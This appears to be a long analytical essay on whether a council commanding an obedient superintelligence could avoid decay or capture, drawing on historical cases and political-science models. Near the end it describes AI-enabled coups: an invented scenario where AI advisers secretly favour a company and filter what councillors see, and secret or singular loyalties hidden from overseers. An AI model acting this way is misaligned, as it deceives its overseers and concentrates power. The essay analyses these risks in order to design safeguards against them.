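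Written constitutions are a closer match for the council's charter. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and found a typical lifespan of about 19 years. They counted a constitution as ended when a country replaced or suspended it, but not when the country amended it. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. Five members who could amend the charter would have little reason to abolish it, so it could last for centuries and still lose every protection that the founders wrote into it.

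Companies die faster than states, but apparently also at a constant rate. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015), whose study Hanson cites in *Will World Government Rot?*, followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. Their half-life was about ten years, regardless of age or industry. Many of these deaths were mergers, so the business may have continued under another name.

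### Very old institutions

The papacy is almost 2,000 years old, and the universities of Bologna and Oxford have taught students for more than 800 years. Sandberg notes that the world's oldest companies tend to be very stable. They are typically Japanese hot-spring inns or breweries, which sell something people always want.

The traits these survivors share may not be what made them last. If 10,000 institutions each had the hazard rate of Arbesman's empires, about 106 would last 1,000 years through luck alone. A historian who studied only those 106 might credit their rituals or their careful training of successors, without knowing how many of the other 9,894 had done the same. The university president Clark Kerr counted about 85 Western institutions that existed by 1520 and still survived in recognisable form, and 70 of them were universities. To judge whether universities are especially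 durable, we would also need to know how many universities had closed.

Some surviving institutions have changed a great deal. Popes ruled much of central Italy until the nineteenth century and now govern only Vatican City, which covers less than one square kilometre. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that traces its origins to 578, was a family business until it became a subsidiary of a larger construction company in 2006. The firm still builds temples, so whether it has survived depends on whether survival means keeping its purpose or staying in the family.

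### Which endings a superintelligence could prevent

*The vulnerability of aging states* lists conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts among the immediate causes of a state's end. A council with an obedient superintelligence and no strong rivals could prevent or survive most of these, though its own members could still stage a coup. If the causes it could eliminate made up nine-tenths of the hazard rate for Arbesman's empires, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from about 1 percent to 63 percent. To reach 90 percent, it would also have to remove more than three-quarters of the remaining risk, which would come mainly from the councillors themselves.

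Nobody knows the real proportion, because these datasets mostly record when states ended and not why. Ciliberti suspects rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. He infers this indirectly from how well a simple growth model fits the size of empires over time, measured by the number of modern countries each empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they fell. A council could likewise look as strong as ever shortly before its end.

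Scheffer and colleagues suggest slower causes of fragility, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. A superintelligence could restore forests and keep track of complicated laws, but it would not stop councillors from enriching themselves or keep a ruling group united over many generations.

Lifespan data may not reveal capture, since they would count a captured council as surviving and an honest one that dissolved itself as having ended. The BBC similarly says that many premodern states were so predatory that their end was not necessarily bad. By one calculation, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum.

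Researchers could apply the same methods to capture if they could date when an institution stopped serving its purpose, which is much harder than dating the fall of a capital. The hazard rates for collapse and capture could be very different. For example, a council with a 0.01 percent yearly risk of collapse and a 1 percent yearly risk of capture would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only a 37 percent chance of avoiding capture for its first century.

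## Evidence that ruling groups weaken over generations

Lifespan data don't show what happened to a state's rulers before it fell. Ibn Khaldun, a scholar born in Tunis in 1332, advised several North African rulers. In *The Muqaddimah*, finished in 1377, he argued that within about four generations a ruling family loses the qualities that brought it to power.

### Solidarity and its loss

Ibn Khaldun's theory centres on asabiyya, usually translated as group feeling or solidarity, which makes people defend one another and press their claims together. Relatives have it most readily, but he thought it really came from long familiarity, such as growing up together and sharing dangers.

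The cycle begins in the desert, where life is hard and people depend on one another. A tribe with strong solidarity conquers a richer people whose rulers have lost theirs. At first the new ruler shares the wealth and honour with those who fought beside him. Then he or one of his heirs claims all of it. He now sees his relatives as rivals, so he drives them from office and appoints clients who owe their positions to him.

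Meanwhile the court gets used to luxury, and soldiers expect higher pay. Tax revenue has a limit, so the army shrinks. For example, a treasury with 1,000 gold coins a year to spend can pay 100 soldiers 10 coins each, but only 50 soldiers 20 coins each. The founders' grandchildren have never known hardship and cannot defend themselves. The ruler may hire tougher outsiders, which can revive the dynasty for a while, but eventually another group with strong solidarity overthrows it.

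Ibn Khaldun counted forty years as a generation and thought that dynasties rarely outlast three generations, or 120 years. He also thought that a family's prestige fades as its members forget how it was founded. The founder knows how hard he worked to succeed. His son learned from him in person, which Ibn Khaldun considered inferior to doing the work himself. The grandson relies on tradition, and the great-grandson thinks people obey him because of his birth.

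The empires Arbesman studied lasted about 220 years on average, nearly twice the 120 years Ibn Khaldun gave for a dynasty, though an empire can outlive several dynasties. His theory is also hard to refute, because he allowed that a worn-out dynasty may survive if nobody attacks it.

That exception might well apply to the council. *Excerpt from the Muqaddimah* describes old dynasties that no longer need solidarity because their subjects cannot remember living any other way. Such a dynasty keeps weakening inside, but hired soldiers are enough to protect it, and hardly anyone thinks of rebelling. A council with machine soldiers and no rivals would be equally safe from the start, so Ibn Khaldun's theory suggests that it could decay for a very long time without falling.

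### An index of political stress

Peter Turchin has tried to describe the rise and fall of states with equations. His structural-demographic theory, which builds on Jack Goldstone's studies of the English Civil War and other revolutions, divides a society into the general population, the elites and the state.

When a population outgrows its economy, wages fall and employers and landowners get richer. More families join the elite, but the number of high offices hardly changes, so more people seek elite positions than can hold them. This is called elite overproduction. Disappointed aspirants form factions and recruit followers among the poor, while the government runs short of money and loses public trust.

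Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, found this pattern in China's last dynasty. The population grew fourfold while the number of elite positions stagnated. They argue that neither natural disasters nor foreign incursions would have brought down the dynasty without these internal pressures. Turchin was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent test of his theory.

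The theory multiplies the three pressures together to get a Political Stress Indicator. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) give the version for the modern United States in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*.

| Pressure | What enters the term |
|---|---|
| Popular hardship | (GDP per person ÷ typical wage) × share of people living in cities × share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite competition | (GDP per person ÷ average elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government posts) |
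| State weakness | (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government |

The index multiplies the three pressures to reflect the idea that each makes the others worse. It rises eightfold if all three double, and is zero if any one is zero.

The size of the elite enters the elite term twice. Let e be the number of elites as a share of the population, w the typical wage divided by GDP per person, and λ the share of people in the labour force. The model assumes that elites divide the output that workers do not receive, so average elite income relative to GDP per person is (1 − λw)/e. The elite term is therefore proportional to e²/(1 − λw). If e doubles while w, λ and the number of posts per person stay the same, elite competition quadruples.

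### The 2010 forecast and its critics

Turchin predicted in *Nature* in 2010 that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, although violent unrest in the major Western countries had been declining for decades. Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of riots and anti-government demonstrations involving about 100 people or more. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Most of the American increase was peaceful, with about five demonstrations for every riot.

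Turchin deserves credit for a public, dated forecast that contradicted the trend, but he predicted only one broad change and helped to grade the forecast himself. He and Korotayev compared their data with a list of American political violence from a second database, whose 1,590 events Turchin described in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012). The lists broadly agreed, but the comparison stops in 2010, just as the forecast period begins. Unrest rose in all five countries after 2010, although their earlier peaks had come at different times. A shared cause, such as the financial crisis or social media, could explain the simultaneous rise without elite overproduction.

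It is also unclear which part of Turchin's work the decade confirmed. An early blog post about the forecast, *usa beware 2020*, described a 50-year cycle of American unrest due to peak around 2020 and a longer cycle due to peak around 2040. But Turchin and Korotayev left the 50-year cycle out of their model and say the forecast rested on the slower pressures.

*The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) tested the theory on American data and rejected three of its predictions. Turchin had blamed falling relative wages on an oversupply of workers. Georgescu cites estimates that labour supply explains only about 11 percent of the variation in wage changes between 1980 and 2016, while automation explains 63 percent. Elite incomes kept rising as relative wages fell, whereas the theory predicted that they would rise and then fall. She concluded that inequality, not elite overproduction,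 had driven the recent rise in the stress index. She accepts that the theory has support in pre-industrial societies.

Historians have doubts about the older cases too. In *Fireside Friday* (2021), the historian Bret Devereaux doubts that anyone can measure elite overproduction even in ancient Rome, one of the best-documented ancient societies. Estimates of the population of Roman Italy range from about 5 million to 15 or 20 million. Historians have at best one figure for the size of the top wealth class, from 225 BC, and the ancient writer who reported it may have added it up wrongly. Devereaux suspects that researchers assume elite overproduction and then read it into the little data that survives. He also objects that proponents of this kind of megahistory make sweeping claims and retreat to modest ones when challenged.

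In *on testing theories in history*, Turchin replied that the elite overproduction thesis had done quite well in empirical tests. He and Korotayev list about twenty crises studied in detail. But they acknowledge that the first tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same data to build the theory, and that each country needs its own version of the model. Tailoring the model is reasonable, since a Qing examination candidate has little in common with an American law graduate, but it also lets researchers choose whichever measure of the elite fits best. I would treat elite overproduction as a plausible cause of conflict and put little weight on the exact value of the index.

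### What happens when heirs take over

Researchers can test part of Ibn Khaldun's argument more rigorously by looking at heirs. Simply comparing heirs with other leaders would be misleading, because a family might appoint an heir only when the business is in trouble, or only when it is safe. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2007) avoids this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child as a natural experiment. It covers 5,334 changes of chief executive in Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. A relative took over 39 percent of the time when the first child was a boy, and 29.4 percent of the time when it was a girl.

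Chance determines a baby's sex, and the two groups of firms were similar in size, age and profitability at the time of succession. If firms with firstborn sons do worse afterwards, the extra family successions are probably the reason. Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that choosing a relative lowered annual operating profit by at least $4 for every $100 of assets. The damage was greatest in larger firms, fast-growing industries and industries with highly skilled workers. The estimate applies only to firms whose choice of successor depended on the sex of the first child.

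Political heirs in India also do badly. George (2019), in *Like Father, Like Son?*, compared places where a relative of a former officeholder narrowly won an election with places where one narrowly lost. Villages represented by an heir ended up with fewer household assets and worse public services. *Inherent Quality or Nepotism?*, which also used close elections, found that dynastic politicians did worse on economic growth, crime and the use of development funds.

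Founders of Indian dynasties, however, did better than other politicians. Politicians with a son were twice as likely to found a dynasty as those with only daughters, and they completed slightly more local projects, apparently because they wanted to leave their heirs a good reputation. Their constituencies developed faster at first, then fell behind when the sons took over. George attributes about 40 percent of the heirs' poor performance to inherited voter loyalty, which makes it safer for them to do little.

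A superintelligence could largely compensate for an heir's lack of talent. But it would not make him work hard or care about the public, and an heir with a safe seat would have even less to fear than an Indian politician who inherited his father's voters. Relying on the superintelligence might also erode the skills he needs to question it.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studied 339 European monarchs in 13 states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Royal families married their relatives for generations without knowing the genetic risks, which made some heirs less able than others for reasons unrelated to the state of the country. Carlos II of Spain, for example, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. The study used these differences in inbreeding to estimate the effect of a ruler's ability. A ruler one standard deviation more able expanded the state's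 territory by about 16 percent and its urban population by 14 percent.

A monarch's ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other institutions placed substantial limits on him. This suggests that founders who expect some bad heirs should worry more about what a councillor can do alone than about how to breed or educate good heirs. But a parliament could refuse a king money and soldiers, while a council that commands a superintelligence would not need anyone else to provide them.

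### Sixteen aspirants for every seat

Suppose a larger commanding body has 50 seats that all fall vacant once a generation. Every member brings forward two qualified successors, perhaps a daughter and a talented assistant. Those who fail to win a seat keep their connections and ambitions, and each later brings forward two successors too.

| Generation | Aspirants | Aspirants per seat | People left without a seat |
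|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 150 |
| 3 | 400 | 8 | 350 |
| 4 | 800 | 16 | 750 |

By the fourth generation, an aspirant who has prepared all her life has about a 6 percent chance of a seat. Adding seats would help only briefly, because the body would need 800 to seat everyone, and the next generation would bring 1,600 aspirants.

The founders could slow this down by letting only sitting members nominate successors. Each generation would then have 100 aspirants, still two per seat. But members would have complete control over who followed them, so their families could easily become dynasties.

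### Whether abundance softens the contest

Turchin's index describes states that need revenue, so a low score should not reassure a council with an obedient superintelligence. Such a council would never need to borrow. With no debt, the index's state-weakness term is zero, which makes the whole index zero however many people are competing for power. That result is implausible because rich people with no debts can still plot against one another.

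Turchin's elite term, which measures competition among elites, is more useful. The number of aspirants grows eightfold between the first and fourth generations. If they share a fixed surplus, and the population and number of posts stay the same, the term rises 64-fold. If the superintelligence instead keeps each aspirant's wealth the same relative to the average person's, the term rises only eightfold. Abundance would therefore end the competition for money but not for office.

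Even this benefit depends on how the council distributes the wealth. The index measures elite incomes relative to the average, so making everyone ten times richer would not change it. People who live well may care less about their rank than the formula implies, but Turchin and Korotayev argue from historical cases that better living standards do not end instability until elite overproduction also reverses.

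*Squeezed from the top*, a study of Chile, likewise found that tension among elites rose before the 1973 coup and the mass protests of 2019. In the 1980s, hardship and fiscal stress grew without a similar rise in tension among elites, and protests did not change the country's institutions. One country's history is weak evidence, and the study says it is too early to draw a conclusion.

Some people who now seek power to get rich would presumably stop. But machines would also do the work of generals, lawyers and company directors, so ambitious people would have fewer other ways to become important, and more of them might want one of the 50 seats.

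The losers would find it hard to start a revolution if the council kept the public comfortable. Their best chance would be to work from inside the institution. One of them might befriend the secretary who words the orders, or offer a council member support against a colleague in return for the next vacant seat.

### Solidarity without danger

The danger that created the council's solidarity could disappear as soon as the council took command. Its founders might have gone through a war together, or a frightening race to build superintelligence, but their successors would grow up with a machine that protected them from almost everything.

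Ibn Khaldun thought that shared experience could create solidarity between people who were not related, which suggests a substitute. Candidates could spend ten years together doing hard and sometimes risky work, such as rescuing people after earthquakes. But they would know that the superintelligence could do the job better and save them if anything went wrong. Because anyone could call off the hardship, it probably would not create the same solidarity as hardship that nobody chose.

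The council could also recruit people from hard backgrounds. In *The Muqaddimah*, the rulers of Egypt keep bringing in new slave soldiers because the children of earlier ones have grown up in comfort. This would work only while some people still lived hard lives, and a council that served everyone would be trying to end that hardship. A third substitute is an enemy. Members who felt they were drifting apart might exaggerate or provoke a foreign threat to keep themselves united, and the public would suffer as a result.

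Solidarity among rulers can harm the people they rule. The tribes Ibn Khaldun described used theirs to conquer their neighbours and take their property. Five close friends on a council of nine could divide the benefits of office among themselves for decades. If they distrusted one another, one of them might expose the scheme. Losing solidarity would make the council worse at acting together, which is decay, but it could also make capture harder.

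### Very long lives

Ibn Khaldun's cycle depends on generations, so longer lives should slow it. If the council's founders lived for 500 years, members who joined in the council's third century could still learn from founders who remembered why each rule existed. A superintelligence could preserve the founders' words after their deaths, but Ibn Khaldun would have considered an archive a poor substitute for their experience.

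Long life would not protect founders from the effects of comfort. Ibn Khaldun noted that even the first ruler of a dynasty may claim all the glory for himself. A founder who remembered the early dangers perfectly could still come to think, after two centuries in a palace, that she deserved to live there.

Fewer successions would mean fewer bad heirs, but more aspirants would be waiting for each seat. Suppose the 50 original members kept their seats for four generations, and the aspirants lived just as long. When the seats finally opened, all 1,500 aspirants from the table would still be waiting, or 30 for each seat. The oldest would have waited about a century, and during that time they might have considered removing a member to open a seat sooner.

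## Historical cases of guards, eunuchs and stewards who took power

A person who cannot get a seat on a ruling body may still gain power over it by controlling what its members depend on. The imperial guard in Rome, palace eunuchs in Tang China and the stewards of the Frankish kings all did this. In each case the ruler's title survived long after others had begun to decide who held it or how he used its powers.

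### The Praetorian Guard

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, kept a bodyguard after he defeated his last rival in 31 BC. Kerr (1991), in *The Role and Character of the Praetorian Guard and the Praetorian Prefecture*, writes that it had nine units of 500 men, whose main job was to deter conspirators. Augustus did not want to look like a tyrant, so his palace guards wore civilian togas over their swords.

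Under the next emperor, Tiberius, Sejanus commanded the guard. He moved the units from their scattered quarters into a single camp, arguing that the men would be better disciplined away from the city's temptations and could respond to an emergency together. Tacitus, in *The Annals*, calls these reasons pretexts, though they were sensible. The camp also let Sejanus give every guardsman the same order at once. He chose the officers, and he became the only person Tiberius spoke to freely. Sejanus fell from power in AD 31, when Tiberius turned against him, but the guard stayed in the single camp.

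Ten years later the guard chose an emperor. After the murder of the emperor Caligula, senators hoped to restore the republic, which would have had little need for an imperial guard. Guardsmen found Caligula's uncle Claudius and took him to their camp, where he promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, or about five years' pay. The Senate gave in. Kerr thinks that no new emperor could do without the guard's approval after that. In 68 the guardsmen abandoned Nero for Galba, and in 69 they replaced Galba with Otho, mainly because Galba would not pay a bonus promised in his name. Later that year, the guardsmen of the emperor Vitellius refused to let him abdicate.

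In 193, Roman guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax after he had ruled for 87 days. Cassius Dio, who was a senator in Rome at the time, describes the killing in *Roman History* (1927 edition). Pertinax had promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces but found only a million in the treasury, enough for about 83 men. He raised the rest by selling his predecessor's possessions. He also stopped the soldiers from plundering and the palace servants from misbehaving, so both groups hated him. When about 200 guardsmen marched on the palace, the servants opened the doors to them.

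Two men then bid for the throne. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was inside the camp, and a rich senator, Didius Julianus, stood at the gate while soldiers carried offers between them. The price had reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier when Julianus raised it by 5,000 in a single bid. He also warned the soldiers that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax. That evening Julianus went to the Senate, surrounded the building with troops and told the senators that he had come alone to ask them to ratify his appointment, which they did. Dio had opposed Julianus in court and openly despised him, so he may have made the bargaining sound more like an auction than it was.

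Julianus ruled for 66 days. Three provincial governors, each with three legions, rebelled, and one of them, Severus, marched on Rome. The guardsmen had grown used to comfort and were poor soldiers. Severus offered to spare them if they handed over the killers of Pertinax. They agreed, and the Senate condemned Julianus to death.

The Praetorian Guard controlled force only in Rome. It could kill an emperor, but it could not collect taxes in Syria or command the armies on the Danube. People in the provinces obeyed the emperor's title, and their taxes paid the guardsmen. So the guardsmen had good reason to sell the title instead of abolishing it.

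### The eunuchs of the Tang palace

The Tang emperors, who ruled China from 618 to 907, learned to distrust generals after one of them, An Lushan, started a devastating rebellion in 755. In 783 mutinous soldiers drove Emperor Dezong from his capital, and his eunuchs stayed with him. He later gave eunuchs command of the palace army. They must have seemed a safe choice, because they could not father heirs and owed their positions to the emperor. They also carried documents between him and his ministers, so the same small group now controlled both the palace army and access to the emperor.

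Emperor Xianzong died suddenly in 820, reportedly at the hands of a eunuch, and eunuchs put most of his successors on the throne. A few years later, one group of eunuchs murdered the teenage Emperor Jingzong. A rival group killed the murderers and installed Jingzong's brother, Wenzong.

Wenzong tried to free himself from the eunuchs in 835. His allies announced that sweet dew, a lucky omen, had fallen on a tree near a guardhouse, and they hid armed men there to kill the eunuchs who came to inspect it. The eunuchs noticed the soldiers, ran back to the emperor and carried him into the inner palace. They also commanded the palace army, and its troops killed more than a thousand people, including the chief ministers. Wenzong kept his throne for another five years. He complained that he was worse off than earlier weak monarchs, because great lords had controlled them and his own slaves controlled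 him.

One of the dynasty's official histories includes a retirement speech by Qiu Shiliang, the eunuch who led the killings. He advises his colleagues to keep the emperor busy with new amusements and away from books and scholars, so that he takes no interest in government. Scholars who hated the eunuchs wrote these histories, so they may have invented the speech, but the method would work on any ruler who learns about the world through his servants.

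The eunuchs needed an emperor because nobody would have accepted a eunuch on the throne. Even provincial governors who ignored most orders from the capital still recognised the dynasty. In 900 a group of eunuchs locked up Emperor Zhaozong and passed him food through a hole in the wall, but they still put his son on the throne. The warlord Zhu Wen massacred the palace eunuchs in 903, which left the emperor dependent on him. Zhu Wen had the emperor murdered the next year and took the throne himself in 907.

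### The mayors of the palace

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. The mayor of the palace began as the manager of the king's household, which gave him influence over the royal estates and over who received land and offices. After King Dagobert died in 639, several kings inherited the throne as children. Mayors governed for them, and nobles learned to take their requests to the mayor.

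Einhard, in *The Life of Charlemagne*, portrays the last of these kings as little more than an actor. He sat on the throne with his long hair and beard, and gave foreign ambassadors answers that the mayor had suggested or dictated. He owned one country estate with a few servants, and travelled in an ox cart. The mayor, whose office by then passed from father to son, handled everything else.

Einhard is a biased source, because Charlemagne had brought him up and Charlemagne's father, the mayor Pepin, took the throne from the last Merovingian king in 751. Surviving court judgments show an earlier king, Childebert III, deciding cases against the mayor's family around 700. The kings probably lost power later and less completely than Einhard implies.

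The mayors ran the government for generations before they took the crown, because the Franks expected their kings to come from one family, the Merovingians. In the 650s a mayor called Grimoald arranged for his own son to become king, and was killed for it. Pepin's father, Charles Martel, governed without a king for his last four years but never called himself one. Before Pepin took the title, he got the pope's approval, which gave him a claim that could compete with Merovingian descent.

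### How common such seizures are

Three famous seizures of power can show how an intermediary succeeds, but not how often. Many guards and officials had similar opportunities and did not use them. The Swiss Guard has protected popes since 1506, and most of its men died in 1527 while Clement VII escaped an invading army. Civil servants have written the minutes of British cabinet meetings since 1916 without taking over the government. Ministers can correct the minutes, meet without the secretaries, and get information from their own departments and from newspapers, while Wenzong had few such alternatives.

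Even the Praetorians were loyal most of the time. Kerr argues that a few episodes should not obscure a hundred years of fidelity, and he credits the guard with crushing serious conspiracies in 48 and 65, though he thinks it mostly wanted to protect its privileges. But the guard chose Claudius as emperor only about 70 years after Augustus's victory, which is less reassuring for a body that has to last for centuries. If the council of nine reviewed its own staff after fifty years and found no sign of disloyalty, it would know no more than a Roman could have known under Tiberius, before the guard chose Claudius.

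Modern data give a better idea of where the danger to rulers comes from. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish the cause in 303 cases.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
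| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik left out dictators who died naturally or handed over power by an established procedure, so the share of all dictators removed by insiders is less than two-thirds. The number of coups also depends on definitions. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites one dataset with 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024, and another with only about 145 irregular exits of any kind between 1945 and 2015. Coups account for more than half of the exits in the second dataset, too.

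Svolik counts ministers and party colleagues as insiders, as well as soldiers. One example is Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Some of the 205 removals therefore resemble one councillor ousting another, and replacing the council's human servants with machines would not prevent that.

### Loyalty, competence and the guard's incentives

A ruler can try to avoid usurpers by choosing loyal servants, but *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a 2011 model by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why those servants tend to be less able. An able vizier can judge how dangerous the ruler's enemies are, so he also knows when he would gain by betraying the ruler. A less able one is more loyal and will work for less. The ruler still avoids complete fools, because they waste resources on threats that do not exist. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So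 Incompetent*, Sonin calls this a "toy model" that illustrates events well but cannot produce precise forecasts.

Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, observe that dictators almost always end up poorly informed, among loyal but incompetent subordinates. Repression can make this problem worse. In another of their models, it makes losing office more dangerous for the ruler, who then cares even more about loyalty and makes worse decisions. In the vizier model, the servant chooses whether to betray his master to an enemy. Gehlbach, a political scientist, describes a model in progress in which the servant can try to become the ruler, as Pepin did.

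Political scientists call the broader problem the guardianship dilemma: a guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual version overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. If those enemies are dangerous enough, he would rather remain a general.

Their model makes this precise. Let the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, the guard a strength of x and the outside enemy a strength of T. A coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1). The guard then defeats the enemy with probability x/(x + T), whether it serves the old ruler or the new one. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, keeping his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. Loyalty is therefore worth bx/(x + T), and a coup is worth the product of the two probabilities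 minus c. He stays loyal if:

T ≥ (x/c) × (x/(x + 1) − b − c)

Suppose the guard is four times as strong as the ruler's own defences, so a coup has an 80 percent chance of success. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the general stays loyal when the enemy's strength is 8 or more.

| Strength of the enemy (T) | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
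| 16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can prevent a coup by limiting the general's resources. The risk is greater when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. If the ruler gives the general enough resources to fight a strong enemy, and the general learns that the enemy is weak, the general can seize power with little to fear from the enemy afterwards.

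McMahon and Slantchev also dispute the idea that rulers should prefer mediocre generals. In their model, soldiers are expensive but the ruler pays nothing extra for talent, so it is better to hire the best general and give him a smaller army. They doubt that a ruler who faces a real enemy would want a vizier who is likely to lose to it. Both models could be right about different jobs, since a bad private secretary may do much less harm than a general who loses a war.

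Soldiers can also betray a ruler by failing to defend him. Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to fight for the old one. The Praetorians seem to have expected to keep their positions when they abandoned Julianus, but Severus dismissed them and filled the guard with his own men.

For a council with no rivals, T is zero, so there is no enemy to discourage a coup. A human guard in the example would gain 0.70 from a coup and only 0.50 from loyalty. The council could change this by weakening the guard, rewarding the guard better, or no longer using human guards.

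### Where the intermediary could go

An obedient superintelligence would seem to solve the vizier problem, because the council would no longer have to trade loyalty against competence. It could guard the councillors without asking for a bonus, carry their messages without withholding any, and administer their estates without building a following among the nobles. If it is in fact obedient, nobody could bribe it. Human guards, eunuchs and stewards could well disappear.

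But the superintelligence has to know who its commanders are and what they have ordered, and the commanders have to learn what it has done. People could keep important jobs passing on each kind of information.

Suppose a registrar keeps the list of authorised councillors. A member dies, two candidates claim her seat, and the charter is unclear. The superintelligence will obey whichever candidate the registrar adds to the list. The registrar commands no troops, but his decision resembles the eunuchs' choice of emperors. If the remaining councillors are split four to four, his choice would also decide every vote.

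The engineers who maintain the system might decide when to replace the superintelligence with a new version, and the councillors would have to trust their word that the new version obeyed the same people. The secretary who words the orders already has some of a mayor's power, and she would have more if she also summarised the results. She could sway a vote by describing a plan as "the cautious option" or leaving its main drawback to the last paragraph, even if every statement were accurate and the superintelligence did exactly what the nine voted for.

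80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes an invented scenario with a council of this size. A company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, economic models produced for the council predict disaster, and he gives up. Eventually the AI systems of Apex and its partner draft most proposals and evaluate the options, while their security rules determine what the other members see. The executives could seize the council openly but don't need to. The AI systems in the scenario secretly favour Apex, so they are not obedient in the sense assumed here. A company could achieve part of the same result with honest systems by choosing which questions they answered.

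The council could also give these jobs to the superintelligence, which could draft its own questions, summarise its own answers and check a councillor's identity better than any clerk. Someone would still have to write its rules, including who counts as a councillor and which matters should go to the council.

The volume of work makes the second rule important. Suppose the superintelligence runs so much of the world that 10,000 decisions a day could reasonably go to the council. A councillor who works ten hours a day and spends five minutes on each decision can consider 120 of them, or 1.2 percent. Whoever sets the rule for choosing those 120 has a large say in what the council governs.

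A registrar or secretary who usurped the council's power would have strong reason to keep the nine councillors in office. Roman guardsmen could murder an emperor and find another because soldiers and taxpayers would usually obey the new one. But a superintelligence that accepts orders only from nine named people would check every time that an order came from them. The usurper would therefore do best to keep the councillors alive, comfortable and incurious, much as Qiu Shiliang is supposed to have advised his fellow eunuchs to do with emperors.

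The council would have one defence that Tiberius and Wenzong lacked, because any member could ask the superintelligence directly whether a summary had left out something important, and an obedient system would tell her. The founders could protect this defence by giving each councillor private access that no member of staff could restrict, which would require almost no resources. A councillor would still have to be suspicious enough to ask, and a member whom the registrar had struck off the list would get no answer.

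Rescue from outside would be less likely. Severus overthrew the emperor the Praetorians had chosen, and Zhu Wen ended the eunuchs' power. Both men had armies that the guards and eunuchs did not control. If the council's machines could defeat any army, they would also protect whoever controlled the council.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

The secretary's methods leave the superintelligence obedient to the nine. "AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers more direct routes to power and focuses on the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

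One danger is singular loyalty, where an institution builds its AI workforce to be loyal to a single leader. This can happen openly, for example if the council gives its chair sole command of the security machines during an emergency and the chair never returns it. A coup leader could later replace even his own human supporters with machines.

Secret loyalties, like the one in *AI 2027*, would make the assumption of obedience false. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about people inside AI projects, whose systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to each new generation. The loyalty could be very hard to detect, especially if the overseers have weaker systems than the project.

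The last danger is exclusive access, which gives a few people capabilities that nobody else can match. A councillor with sole access to the newest version might use its advice to make the system loyal to one person or to hide a secret loyalty.

Forethought proposes that AI developers write rules that forbid their systems from assisting coups, and test whether the systems follow them. Developers should audit their models for secret loyalties, build security that works even against their own senior executives, and share information and capabilities with several independent groups. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

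Several of these proposals would be hard to fit with the council's design. Forethought advises against putting all advanced AI into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and a council that commands the only superintelligence has done something very similar. The founders could still use separate systems, each with different engineers, for the weapons, the register of members and the audits, so that no single group of staff could control all of them.

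Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It still expects them to help, partly because no leader could remove all of them alone, and partly because some people consider a coup only once they see a clear opportunity. The scattered quarters of Augustus's guard were one such safeguard, and Sejanus gave respectable reasons for ending them. A later official could give the same reasons for merging the council's separate systems: one system would be easier to manage and faster in an emergency. The charter could let the thousand randomly chosen citizens decide on any such merger, rather than five members.

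## Historical cases of recovery from capture

Captured institutions have sometimes recovered. Around 1780, officials in Britain and Sweden commonly treated public posts as private property, and a century later American city governments routinely traded contracts for bribes. All three countries had much cleaner governments by the 1920s. Such recoveries are unusual. *Myndigheter att lita på* (Rothstein, 2018) estimates that about three-quarters of the world's people live in countries with extensive corruption. The recoveries also owed a lot to pressures that a council with a superintelligence might never face, such as a lost war or a rival party.

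### Britain

British reform began during the war that Britain lost to its American colonies. In April 1780 the House of Commons resolved that the influence of the Crown had increased and ought to be diminished. Ministers bought much of that influence with sinecures, which were paid posts with little or no work. In 1782 Parliament abolished more than a hundred offices, barred government contractors from the Commons and took the vote away from revenue officers, who had usually voted as the government wished. Later governments often closed a sinecure only after its holder died, so fewer people had a reason to resist.

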